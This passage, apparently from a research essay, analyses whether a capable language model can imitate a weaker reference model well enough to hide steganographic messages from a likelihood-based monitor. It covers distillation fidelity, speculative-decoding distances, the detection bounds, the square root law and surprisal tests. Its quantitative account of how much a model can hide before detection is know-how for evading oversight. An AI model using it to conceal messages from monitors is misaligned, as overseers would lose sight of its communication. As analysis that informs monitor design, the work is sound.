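The usefulness of the bound depends on the size of w. A reference model with 1.5 billion parameters is one of an enormous number of possible models. If only a hundredth of a bit per parameter affects its output, and nothing in the capable model's training favoured the right values, then log₂(1/w) is 15 million bits, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for a text of ordinary length. Rough approximations of the reference model can have far more weight, but the gap they leave on each token does not shrink as the text grows. If the capable model's training data included a lot of the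 reference model's output, w would be larger, by an unknown amount.

### Training the capable model on the reference model's output

Being capable does not by itself enable a model to reproduce P, but someone could train it to do so. Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to compress large models into small ones, and they judge it by how well the student performs. Fidelity instead measures how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's.

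Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how closely a student network matches its teacher when capacity is not the obstacle. They gave both networks the same architecture, so the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution for the student. In one experiment with 20-layer classifiers that sorted images into 100 categories, the student's top choice matched the teacher's on only 77 per cent of new images. The average KL divergence from teacher to student was 0.836, or about 1.2 bits per image if the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

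Even this agreement partly reflects accuracy, since two classifiers agree whenever both are right. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Stanton and colleagues then investigated why the student did not match the teacher. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points, and extra training pictures helped a little. Even on the pictures used for distillation, agreement was only 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000. They concluded that the optimisation was failing, because training settled on a different solution from the teacher's.

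Two of their results bear on the objection about initialisation. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no measurable difference to its predictions. But agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent when they started it from a rough version of the teacher's final weights, a blend of 37.5 per cent of those weights and 62.5 per cent random ones.

A model can match its teacher closely in easy cases. A small classifier of handwritten digits reached over 99 per cent agreement with its teacher after training on a very large set of extra images. Agreement was lower, at 86 per cent, for networks that judged whether film reviews were favourable, with a divergence of 0.124 nats (about 0.18 bits) per review. But these networks chose between two labels and did not generate text.

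*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments with students larger than their teachers. In one pairing, an image classifier with 11.5 million parameters learned from one with 150,000. Some students trained on up to 20 times as much data as their teachers had seen. As the training data increased, students' rates of agreement with their teachers on training images and on new images converged to a value below 100 per cent, even when the teacher was the smaller network. The students' error rates still came close to their teachers', so a student could nearly match its teacher's overall accuracy without giving the same answer for every image.

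Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that their training settings were not optimal, especially for the small networks, and that differences in architecture may have lowered agreement. They also trained language models, including a student with 110 million parameters that learned from a teacher with 27 million. For these models, they report how well the student predicted books but not how closely it matched the teacher. Once the larger student had seen about 8 per cent as much text as its teacher had, it would have predicted books better by learning from them directly. Ordinary training for performance therefore leads a capable student to diverge from a weak teacher.

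Most work on distilling language models has used students smaller than their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports low fidelity even where distillation improved the student's performance, and only a weak correlation between fidelity and performance. It measures fidelity by how similar the two models' written answers are, and this similarity cannot be converted into a divergence between the models' probabilities.

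The remaining error also depends on the training objective. Training the student on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence, D(P‖Q). In a toy model of language, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* finds that an imperfect student trained this way writes more randomly than the teacher, with entropy higher by exactly the divergence that training fails to remove. This happens because the student's entropy comes to match its average surprisal on the teacher's text, which equals the teacher's entropy plus D(P‖Q).

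To make the imitation gap as small as possible, a capable model would directly minimise D(Q‖P), the reverse KL. Computing it requires the reference model's probabilities for text that the student writes. Training this way tends to produce the opposite error. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the resulting students are often more confident than their teachers and produce less varied text. Both errors should be smaller when the student has spare capacity, but none of these studies measures by how much.

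### Distances from speculative decoding

Engineers have measured the distance between language models' next-token distributions many times for a different purpose. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a cheaper one guess its next few tokens. The cheaper model is called the draft model, and the large one, which checks the guesses in parallel, is called the target model. Write d(x) and t(x) for the probabilities they give to token x. The draft model draws a token from d, and the software accepts it with probability t(x)/d(x), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds one. The average acceptance rate is therefore

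Σ d(x)·min(1, t(x)/d(x)) = Σ min(d(x), t(x))

= 1 − Σ max(t(x) − d(x), 0) = 1 − total variation.

The second line holds because the probabilities t(x) sum to one and the total variation is the sum of the amounts by which t exceeds d. In the weather example, the acceptance rate between P and Q is ½ + ⅛ + ⅛ = ¾, and the total variation is ¼. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits the result to Leviathan and colleagues, who helped introduce the method in 2023.

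Total variation also gives a lower bound on the imitation gap. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap in bits is at least 2.89 times the square of the total variation. For the weather example, this bound is 0.180 bits, close to the true gap of 0.189. There is no corresponding upper bound, since the gap can be infinite.

Only acceptance rates from this sampling rule can be converted. Some systems instead accept a token only if it is the target model's top choice, which can give a very different rate. In an example from *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026), one model gives two tokens probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, and the other gives them 49 and 51. The models' top choices differ, yet the sampling rule accepts 98 per cent of drafted tokens.

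Meng measured the true rate for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, as they solved competition mathematics problems. Neither had trained on the other's output. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, tested small draft networks trained to predict a particular target, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They report the average number of tokens gained per round of checking instead of this rate. If each draft token has the same chance a of acceptance and the draft network proposes seven tokens, that average is 1 + a + a² + … + a⁷, which can be solved for a. The last four rows of the table use this conversion. Zhou and colleagues divided their tasks into halves by the target's entropy, which the table labels "predictable" and "less predictable". Eagle-3 and DSpark are two designs of draft network.

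| Models and material | Temperature | Acceptance rate | Total variation | Minimum gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B relatives, mathematics | 0.3 | 0.927 | 0.073 | 0.015 bits |
| The same | 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.085 | 0.021 bits |
| The same, only words such as "wait" and "however" | 0.6 | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0.13 bits |
| 1.5B model of another family, only those words | 0.6 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.89 bits |
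| Eagle-3, predictable tasks | 1 | about 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 bits |
| Eagle-3, less predictable tasks | 1 | about 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 bits |
| DSpark, predictable tasks | 1 | about 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.04 bits |
| DSpark, less predictable tasks | 1 | about 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.15 bits |

Total variation is symmetric, so Meng's figures also apply if the 7-billion-parameter model is the capable one and its smaller relative is the reference model. They then describe a capable model that makes no attempt at imitation. An average distance of seven or eight percentage points is small, but the two models are close relatives, and most tokens in a mathematical solution are easy to predict. Numbers and operators were accepted at least 93 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement occurred at words that a model uses to start reconsidering its solution, where a draft model from another family was accepted less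 than half the time. The distance did not grow as the text got longer. In both pairings, acceptance was slightly higher in the second half of a solution than in the first, with reliable data up to about 12,000 tokens.

Meng's sampling settings also affect the imitation gap, because both models drew only from their most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model sampling without imitating the smaller model would eventually choose a token that the smaller model's software had cut. Like "hail" in the earlier example, that token would make the gap infinite. The figures of 0.015 and 0.021 bits are therefore gaps that a model might achieve by imitating carefully, and careless imitation would produce much larger ones.

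The draft networks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were trained to imitate the target model using text it generated. They can also read its internal states while drafting, which is far more help than an outside imitator would get. They still miss the target's distribution by 12 to 35 percentage points per token. But they are tiny compared with their target, with one to five layers, so their errors may come mainly from a lack of capacity, which a capable model would not share. Their gaps therefore provide neither a lower nor an upper bound on the error of a large model imitating a small one.

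The conversion is also approximate. *REAL Loss* (2026) points out that accepted tokens follow neither model's distribution, because they have passed a filter. The contexts for later draft tokens in a round are therefore an unusual selection. *Multi-Drafter Speculative Decoding with Alignment Feedback* (2026) reports that the total variation distance between a target and a given draft model changes little, which supports the assumption of a constant rate. However, Zhou and colleagues find that accepted stretches tend to have lower entropy than the positions where drafts fail. If tokens that are easy to draft come in runs, the constant-rate conversion makes the models look closer than they are on average.

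Speculative decoding also has a correction step, which can give a misleading impression of how well one model imitates another. When the software rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gives too little probability, in proportion to max(t(x) − d(x), 0). Accepted tokens contribute min(d(x), t(x)) to the probability of outputting x and replacements contribute the rest, so that probability is exactly t(x). *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) stresses that this holds however poor the draft is. A capable model could use the same procedure in reverse, drafting text that is then corrected using the reference model's probabilities, and the result would follow P exactly. But the correction needs those probabilities at every step, and a capable model with access to them could sample from P directly.

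### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

For a capable model trained on the reference model's text, learning P is nearly the same as being able to sample from it. The model's next-token probabilities are its estimate of P, and the sampling software draws tokens at random according to them. A capable model that has only been instructed to write like the reference model might be able to describe P accurately and still fail to produce text that follows it.

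Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, studied this failure with a biased coin. They asked four language models to output 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. They tried 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, sent each request 100 times in separate conversations, and compared the frequency of 1s with the stated probability. For a coin, the absolute difference between the two is the total variation distance.

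In an initial test, Llama-3.1-70B was shown 100 flips generated by an ordinary program and was usually right about whether they had come from a coin with a given bias. It was much worse at generating flips itself, and its flips leaned towards 1. The total variation distance between its flips and the requested distribution, summed over the 101 probabilities, averaged 19.81 across four wordings of the request, or about 0.20 per probability. The other three models averaged between 20 and 21. Llama's sum ranged from 12.50 to 25.36 depending on the wording, and the best wording differed from model to model. Asking for longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help.

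Xiao and colleagues then tried what they call verbalised rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin, and the language model decides in words whether to accept the result. To produce 1s with probability 0.3, for example, it should accept every 0 and accept a 1 three times in seven. This method cut Llama's sum from 19.81 to 6.08, or an average of 0.06 per probability. Part of what remains is chance, since even a perfect coin would score about 3 with only 100 flips per setting.

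The improvement is odd, because deciding whether to accept a flip is itself a biased coin toss. Some of it came from the wording, since the sum was still only 11.86 when the experimenters always proposed a 1 and the program supplied no randomness. Better arithmetic does not explain the improvement. Llama often calculated the acceptance probability wrongly, and instructions to calculate it correctly raised the sum from 6.08 to 7.36. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the algorithm. The models should always accept one of the two outcomes, and they do this well, so their bias affects only the other outcome.

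Their method closed most of the gap for a coin, but the target probability was in the prompt. To imitate a reference model, a capable model would need P's probabilities for thousands of possible tokens at every step, and the prompt would not contain those. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may flip coins better. The difficulty in sampling disappears if the capable model can run a random number generator or, as the stegosystems do, use an encrypted message in place of random numbers. This difficulty therefore limits a model that works only in prose, but even a model with tools needs P's probabilities.

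### Imitating less skilled writers

Attempts to make strong models write like less skilled people provide some indirect evidence. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write programs containing the kind of logical error a beginner would make. They compared these programs with more than 74,000 distinct faulty programs that students had submitted for 37 exercises.

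In a blind test, two of the researchers judged a mix of real student programs and programs written by Claude Sonnet 4. They took 164 of the 196 artificial programs (84 per cent) for student work. They also rated the artificial errors more plausible than the real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale. Keramati and colleagues do not say how often the two researchers mistook real student work for a machine's, so the 84 per cent may partly reflect a tendency to label any program student work.

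The mix of errors was different, however. Faulty conditions accounted for 46 per cent of the artificial errors and 25 per cent of the students'. Errors that fitted no single category, including programs with several faults at once, accounted for 7 per cent of the artificial errors and 28 per cent of the students'. The total variation distance between the two distributions over all eight categories is about 0.34. Almost every artificial program could plausibly have come from a student, which satisfies the weak reading of "could plausibly have written", but the collection as a whole fails the strict reading.

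More capable models were not consistently better imitators in this study. Keramati and colleagues counted the structural edits needed to turn each artificial program into the most similar student program. The average was 16 edits for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 for GPT-4o, each with its best prompting method, but 81 to 101 for the newer GPT-5, depending on the method. They did not adjust the counts for program length, so GPT-5's counts may be higher only because it wrote longer programs.

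The models in this study imitated human students, whose output distribution nobody can compute, rather than a weaker language model. The instructions also required exactly one error per program, which ruled out some of the variety in real student work, and the models ran mostly at temperature zero, which suppresses random variation. Still, the study suggests that a strong model's imitation of a weak writer can be more regular than the real writing, and that readers who judge one text at a time may not notice.

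### The gap for each kind of access

The table gives the imitation gaps that these measurements support. The figures in bits are minimums derived from total variation, so the true gaps could be considerably larger.

| What the capable model has | Imitation gap |
|---|---|
| The reference model's weights, or unlimited queries | Zero, for the right prompt and settings |
| A stock of the reference model's replies to one prompt | Zero if it only reorders independent replies and uses each once |
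| Training on the reference model's text | Not measured for a larger student; at least 0.04 to 0.35 bits per token for small draft networks imitating a larger model |
| General skill, with no attempt at imitation | At least 0.015 to 0.021 bits per token for two close relatives on mathematics; probably more for unrelated models |
| Instructions to imitate, without tools | Not measured for text; about 0.1 bits or more per coin flip when sampling directly |

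The most important missing measurement is the gap that remains after a larger language model trains on a smaller one's output. The image experiments suggest that this gap would not be zero, but the larger model's spare capacity and good knowledge of the language suggest that it could be well below the gaps of the draft networks. A researcher could measure it without much difficulty by fine-tuning a large open model on text from a small one, generating text from the tuned model, and averaging log Q/P over the tokens, since both models' probabilities are available. None of the studies discussed here does this or measures how the gap depends on how much of the smaller model's text the larger one trains on.

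## How detection grows with the divergence and the length of text

An imitation gap of a hundredth of a bit is too small to detect in one token, but an observer usually has many tokens to judge. The minimum number she needs depends on the best possible test, which requires knowing both P and Q. For a text x, she computes the ratio Q(x)/P(x) and flags the text if the ratio exceeds a threshold. No other test catches more of the capable model's texts at the same rate of false alarms. A test that uses only the reference model has access to P but not Q, so it can at most equal this one.

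### How the gap adds up

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Taking averages gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ (average of D(Q_t‖P_t)), for t from 1 to n.

Q_t and P_t are the two distributions for token t, given the tokens before it, and the average is over openings drawn from Q. If the divergence averages δ per token, a text of n tokens has a total divergence of nδ. The divergences of independent replies also add up, so splitting a message among many short texts does not help against an observer who keeps them all. Because the openings come from Q, the sum also includes any divergence that arises in unusual contexts created by the capable model's own earlier tokens.

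Total variation does not add up like this, because it can never exceed one. In the weather example, where "sunny" has probability ¾ under Q and ½ under P, the best advantage on one token is 0.25. With ten independent tokens, the best test flags the text if "sunny" appears at least seven times. This happens with probability 0.776 under Q and 0.172 under P, so the advantage is 0.60.

This calculation is easy because only the number of "sunny"s matters. In general, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) points out that this makes computing the total variation directly intractable. The divergence is much easier to compute, and several inequalities use it to bound the total variation.

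### Limits on every observer

Suppose an observer raises a false alarm on the reference model's text with probability α and misses the capable model's text with probability β. Her test reduces each text to a yes or a no, and no processing of the data can increase the divergence between two distributions. Therefore

α·log(α/(1−β)) + (1−α)·log((1−α)/β) ≤ D(P‖Q).

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, credits this limit on the two error rates to Cachin. If the observer never raises a false alarm (α = 0), the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−ε), where β is her miss rate and ε is D(P‖Q) in bits. She therefore misses at least half of the capable model's texts when the divergence is one bit, and at least one in 1,024 when it is ten bits.

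The same argument with the distributions swapped gives a bound in terms of the imitation gap, D(Q‖P). If the observer never misses, her false-alarm rate α on the reference model's texts is at least 2^(−D(Q‖P)).

For ten weather tokens, D(P‖Q) is 2.08 bits and D(Q‖P) is 1.89 bits. An observer who raises no false alarms must miss at least 24 per cent of the capable model's texts, and one who misses none must raise a false alarm on at least 27 per cent of the reference model's. Both do far worse than these bounds because P and Q can produce all the same texts, so the first observer can never raise the alarm and the second must always raise it. The bounds limit how well an observer can do, but she may not be able to reach them.

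Pinsker's inequality, which gave the minimum gaps in the speculative-decoding table, also limits her advantage:

total variation ≤ √(D/2),

with D in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). According to Canonne (2022), Pinsker proved a weaker form, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the best constant. Here D can be either D(Q‖P) or D(P‖Q), and the smaller one gives the better limit.

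At two nats, Pinsker's limit reaches one and no longer excludes anything. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality remains useful at any finite divergence:

total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

*On f-Divergences* (2018) treats this bound as a counterpart to Pinsker's inequality, which is tighter when D is below about 1.59 nats. For n independent draws, *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) replaces D in both bounds with n times the divergence of a single draw. By the chain rule, the same substitution works for dependent tokens if δ is their average gap.

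The smallest possible sum of the observer's false-alarm and miss probabilities is one minus the total variation. Another form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a lower bound on this sum. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) quotes a version by Tsybakov in which the sum is at least ½·e^(−D), and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) raises the constant from 0.5 to about 0.69. No observer can therefore eliminate both kinds of error while the divergence is finite.

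These limits hold even for observers with unlimited computing power, so they also hold for the reference model and anyone who runs it. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) proves counterparts of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities for observers with limited computing power, using a divergence that counts only the differences such observers can detect.

### Stein's lemma

Stein's lemma does promise detection, but only in the long run. Suppose the tokens are independent and the observer fixes her false-alarm rate at, for instance, 1 per cent. As n grows, the miss probability of her best test falls roughly as

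2^(−n·D(P‖Q)),

with D(P‖Q) in bits per token. If she instead fixes her miss rate, her false-alarm probability falls roughly as

2^(−n·D(Q‖P)).

If she fixes the share of the capable model's texts that she catches, the imitation gap determines how fast false alarms fall as the text gets longer. If she instead fixes the rate of false alarms, the divergence in Cachin's definition determines how fast misses fall. In the weather example, false alarms eventually halve about every 5.3 tokens in the first case, and misses about every 4.8 tokens in the second. The two rates are nearly equal when the distributions are close.

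Language-model tokens are not independent. Similar results hold for many dependent sources, but only if the sources behave regularly in the long run, for example if the average log-ratio per token converges to a constant. Even then, the lemma gives only the rate in the limit of long texts and can be badly misleading for texts of ordinary length.

### How many tokens an observer needs

Suppose the imitation gap is 0.01 nats (0.0144 bits) per token, slightly less than the smallest gap consistent with Meng's measurements on two related models solving mathematics problems. A coin that lands heads 57 per cent of the time diverges from a fair coin by about the same amount per toss.

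Let L be the log-ratio log(Q/P) for the whole text. By the chain rule, L averages nδ for text from the capable model. If the two distributions are close at every token, L averages about −nδ for text from the reference model. In both cases, L is approximately normal if there are enough tokens and each contributes only a little.

The variance is then about 2nδ. This follows because the average of Q/P over texts drawn from P is exactly one, and a normal log-ratio satisfies that condition only if its mean is minus half its variance. An observer who raises the alarm when L is above zero has the threshold √(nδ/2) standard deviations from each mean. Her advantage is

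2Φ(√(nδ/2)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Tokens | Total gap | Pinsker's limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | Best advantage (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 2 nats | 1 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | none | 0.99998 | 0.97 |

As long as the advantage is small, it grows roughly as the square root of the text's length, so doubling the advantage takes four times as much text. An advantage of 0.38 at 50 tokens is too small to support an accusation, because the test would detect 69 per cent of the capable model's texts but raise a false alarm on 31 per cent of the reference model's.

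For 1 per cent false alarms and 99 per cent detection, the threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations from each mean. That requires a total divergence of 10.8 nats, or about 1,080 tokens at δ = 0.01 nats. At δ = 0.001, the observer needs about 10,800 tokens. Cachin's inequality shows only that any test needs at least 4.5 nats to reach these error rates, or 450 tokens at δ = 0.01.

Stein's lemma, applied naively to the same case, greatly underestimates the miss probability. It gives e^(−10.8), or about one in 50,000, at 1,080 tokens, whereas the normal approximation gives one in 100. The calculation leaves out random variation in L, which is still large compared with the mean at this length.

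The normal approximation works reasonably well even for ten weather tokens, where it gives an advantage of 0.58 compared with the exact value of 0.60. It assumes that the two distributions are close at every token, that the dependence between distant tokens is weak, and that the accumulated gap does not vary greatly from text to text. It fails when most of the divergence comes from rare events.

### An infinite divergence that almost nobody would notice

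A larger divergence does not always make a text easier to detect. Suppose a capable model matches P exactly, except that about one token in a million is a word the reference model never uses. As with "hail" in the earlier example, the imitation gap is infinite from the first token, even though the word rarely appears.

Yet the observer can detect this model only by seeing the forbidden word. Her best advantage on n tokens is

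1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n,

which is about 0.001 for a text of 1,000 tokens. She would need about 693,000 tokens for an even chance of seeing the word once, and 4.6 million for a 99 per cent chance. An infinite imitation gap promises an observer only that, with enough text, she can catch the model without any false alarms.

The reversed divergence, D(P‖Q), describes this case much better. It is only about one millionth of a nat per token, and Cachin's bound on the miss rate of an observer who raises no false alarms holds with equality.

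A large finite divergence can also come with a small total variation. Suppose a capable model samples perfectly from P in 99 per cent of its replies, and in the rest writes one particular reply to which P gives a probability of 2^(−20,000). The divergence is then about 200 bits per reply, but the total variation for a single reply is only 0.01. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, asks how large the total variation can be at a given divergence. The smallest possible value is of no use to an observer, because an event that is rare under the capable model and far less likely under P can produce any divergence with arbitrarily small total variation.

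A small divergence in either direction therefore guarantees that detection is difficult, but a large one does not guarantee that it is easy. A converse needs a further condition, such as a lower limit on the probabilities under P. If P gives every possible token a probability of at least m, and the total variation on one token is v, then the gap in nats satisfies

D(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1 + 2v²/m).

A large gap then does require a large v. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) develops bounds of this kind for finite alphabets. These bounds are of little use for complete texts because some texts have extremely small probabilities.

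A more useful guarantee starts from the total variation at each token. If it is at least v after every possible opening, the best advantage on n tokens is at least

1 − (1 − v²)^(n/2).

The overlap between two next-token distributions P and Q is the sum of √(P(x)·Q(x)) over all tokens x, and it is at most √(1 − v²), where v is their total variation distance. These bounds multiply across tokens, so if v is at least 0.1 after every possible opening, an observer can achieve an advantage of at least 0.99 on 1,000 tokens, whatever the divergence. An average total variation of 0.1 is not enough, because rare openings might account for most of it. Extra text never hurts an observer who knows P and Q, since she can ignore it.

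### What the sender and the observer know

Steganographers have studied how the amount a sender can hide grows with the length of the cover. They call the hidden message the payload. The answer depends on whether the sender and the observer know the source of innocent texts:

| Sender's knowledge of the source | Observer's knowledge of the source | Safe payload for a cover of length n |
|---|---|---|
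| Exact | Exact or imperfect | Grows in proportion to n |
| Imperfect | Exact | Grows in proportion to √n |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | A parallel square root law, under suitable definitions |

This division comes from Ker (2010), *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*. As before, free access to samples can replace exact knowledge. Wang and Moulin find that requiring perfect security does not reduce the amount a sender can hide when covers are made of random bits and the sender may change only a limited number of them.

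The middle row describes most steganography in photographs. The sender alters some pixels of a genuine photograph, the cover, but cannot model photographs well enough to hide the changes completely. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) recounts that Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe rate of hiding would fall as the observer saw more covers. Anderson wrote that "the rate might even tend to zero."

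### The square root law

Filler's simplest version of the law uses a cover of n independent bits, each of which is a 1 with probability p. The sender replaces a fraction b of them with message bits, which are 1s with a different probability, q. The resulting bits are 1s with probability (1 − b)p + bq. For small b, the divergence from cover to stegotext in nats is

D(P‖Q) ≈ n·b²·(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

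The fraction b appears squared because the first-order effects cancel. Every increase in the probability of a 1 comes with an equal decrease in the probability of a 0. To keep the divergence fixed as n grows, the sender has to reduce b in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of replaced bits, n·b, grows as √n. For example, a cover four times as long can hide only twice as much at the same risk of detection.

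If b falls more slowly than 1/√n, the observer can detect the message by counting 1s. The replacements shift the expected count by n·b·(q − p), while ordinary variation in the count grows only as √n. As n grows, her rates of false alarms and misses both approach zero. If b falls faster than 1/√n, the divergence goes to zero and no test can succeed.

A better code can let the sender hide a little more, because the choice of which bits to alter can itself carry information. Filler shows that the payload can then grow as √n·log n, which is still slower than n.

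Because independent bits model photographs poorly, Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the law in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* to sources in which each element depends on the one before it. Experiments also support the law, including tests of three real steganographic methods in the 2008 paper *The square root law of steganographic capacity*. In a sample result that Filler reproduces for the JPEG method F5, the payload that left the detector's error rate unchanged grew as the 0.53 or 0.54 power of the cover size, depending on the error rate chosen. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the tests with newer hiding and detection methods on two large sets of images. She found that the law still held, although √N·log N, where N is the number of pixels, appeared to fit better.

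Ker reports that the law holds only if the key, which tells the receiver which positions carry the message, grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists for long enough covers, although running it might take far too much computation.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the square root law as universal, since some models of steganography allow payloads that grow in proportion to n. It attributes the disagreement to researchers' different views of what makes a stegosystem realistic. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, distinguishes the law as a rule of thumb from its stricter reading and considers the rule of thumb a robust guide.

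### Altering some outputs or imitating all of them

The square root law applies to a capable model only if the model has genuine text from the reference model to alter. The following comparison is derived from the formulas above and is not a published result.

Suppose the capable model receives the reference model's output, alters a fraction b of the items and passes the rest on unchanged. An item may be a token or a complete reply. For simplicity, assume that the items are independent and that the altered ones have distribution R. An observer who does not know which items are altered sees the mixture

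Q = (1 − b)P + bR.

For small b, the gap per item in nats is

D(Q‖P) ≈ b²·C/2, where C = Σ (R(x) − P(x))²/P(x).

If the sender can accept a total gap of B over N items, then N·b²·C/2 must not exceed B. The largest number of items it can alter is therefore

N·b = √(2BN/C),

and the payload grows as √N.

Now suppose the capable model has no genuine output and imitates the reference model at every token with a fixed gap of δ. Its total gap is nδ, so it can write at most

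n = B/δ

tokens before the gap exceeds B. The amount it can hide is at most the entropy of that many tokens. This is a fixed total, not an allowance for each text, if the observer keeps everything the model writes. To write a thousand times as much at the same risk, the model would have to cut its gap per token to a thousandth.

In the weather example, suppose the altered tokens follow the capable model's forecast, with "sunny" at ¾, so C is ¼. Suppose also that the limit B is 0.5 nats, which allows the detector an advantage of about 0.38. A sender with 10,000 genuine tokens can then alter 200 of them, and one with a million can alter 2,000. But a sender that writes every token from the same forecast has a gap of 0.131 nats per token and reaches the limit after about four tokens.

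The sender with genuine text benefits from altering a smaller fraction of it. Halving that fraction halves the payload per item but cuts the gap per item to a quarter. An imitator cannot benefit in this way, because its tokens that carry no message are also imitations and add to the gap.

The result holds only if C is finite. If one in a thousand altered items has zero probability under P, a hundred alterations reveal the sender with a probability of about 10 per cent, however many genuine items surround them. The number of alterations the sender can make at a given risk of detection then stays fixed as N grows. Dependence between tokens also makes alterations easier to detect, since an altered token has to fit the genuine words that follow it.

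The square root law therefore matters for a capable model that lacks unrestricted access to the reference model, such as one that edits the reference model's drafts but cannot get new ones.

### When the observer's knowledge is imperfect

The derivation assumes that the observer knows P exactly. Ker's 2010 paper on imperfect information drops that assumption and proves a result parallel to the square root law, given a suitable formalisation of the problem.

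A simple calculation, separate from Ker's proof, shows why a square root can survive and when it disappears. Suppose the observer has no formula for P but has M genuine weather tokens, and she compares how often "sunny" occurs in them and in N suspect tokens. The standard error of the difference is

½·√(1/M + 1/N).

If she collects as many genuine tokens as suspect ones, this error is only √2 times what it would be if she knew P, so the safe payload still grows as √N. If her stock of genuine tokens stays fixed, the uncertainty in her estimate of P never disappears. With M = 10,000, the standard error is always above 0.005. A sender that alters 2 per cent of the tokens shifts the frequency of "sunny" by 0.005. It can keep doing so indefinitely without this test becoming reliable, so its payload grows in proportion to N.

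A reference model that uses a guessed prompt or guessed sampling settings may have the same limitation, because some uncertainty about P may remain however long the text is.

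## Tests the reference model can run with its own likelihoods

The test in the last section compares Q(x) with P(x), and it is the best possible test by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). The reference model can't run it because it can compute only P(x).

Suppose an observer draws up a list of texts that will trigger an alarm. Each text x on the list adds P(x) to her false-alarm rate and Q(x) to her detection rate, so she should spend her allowance of false alarms on the texts with the highest ratio Q(x)/P(x). To prove this, let S be the list of all texts whose ratio exceeds some threshold k, and let S′ be any other list with no more false alarms. Every text on S but not S′ has Q(x) > k·P(x), and every text on S′ but not S has Q(x) ≤ k·P(x). Therefore

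Q(S) − Q(S′) ≥ k·(P(S) − P(S′)) ≥ 0,

and S catches at least as many of the capable model's texts as S′ does.

In the weather example, Q/P is 3/2 for "sunny" and 1/2 for "cloudy" and "wet". The observer should therefore be suspicious of "sunny", even though it is the reference model's most likely token. A checker that treated improbable text as suspicious would flag "cloudy" and "wet" instead. A checker cannot rank texts by suspicion using P alone, because any list of texts to flag is the best list against some Q, namely P restricted to those texts, and is useless against any Q that avoids them. A checker with only P can test whether a text is typical of P, but it has to choose in advance which departures to look for.

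### Surprisal compared with entropy

The simplest such test compares a text's surprisal with the entropy of the reference model's predictions. For a text of n tokens it computes

T = (1/n) · Σ [−log₂ P_t(x_t) − H(P_t)],

where H(P_t) is the entropy of the reference model's distribution for token t. Subtracting the entropy matters because some passages are easy to predict whoever writes them.

If the reference model wrote the text, each term averages zero, since entropy is by definition the average surprisal of tokens drawn from P_t. If the capable model wrote it, the average surprisal splits into two parts:

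average of −log₂ P = average of log₂(Q/P) + average of −log₂ Q = D(Q‖P) + H(Q).

The mean of T is therefore D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P), averaged over the tokens of the text. In the weather example this is 0.189 + 1.061 − 1.5 = −0.25 bits. The capable model's text is less surprising than genuine text even though it comes from the wrong distribution, so the checker has to flag values of T that are too low as well as too high.

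*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) uses the same decomposition to explain why generative models can give high likelihoods to data unlike their training data. A single-colour image, for example, has so little entropy that its likelihood is high. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to correct this by perturbing suspect inputs to raise their entropy, because nobody can adjust the divergence term without knowing Q.

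The surprisal test works well when the capable model samples from P at a slightly wrong temperature. In that case, log(Q/P) for each token is approximately proportional to the token's surprisal minus the entropy of P at that position, so the test is nearly the likelihood-ratio test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test can do much better at the same false-positive rate. In the weather example, Q is P at a temperature of about 0.39, and counting "sunny"s, the best test on ten tokens in the last section, is equivalent to the surprisal test.

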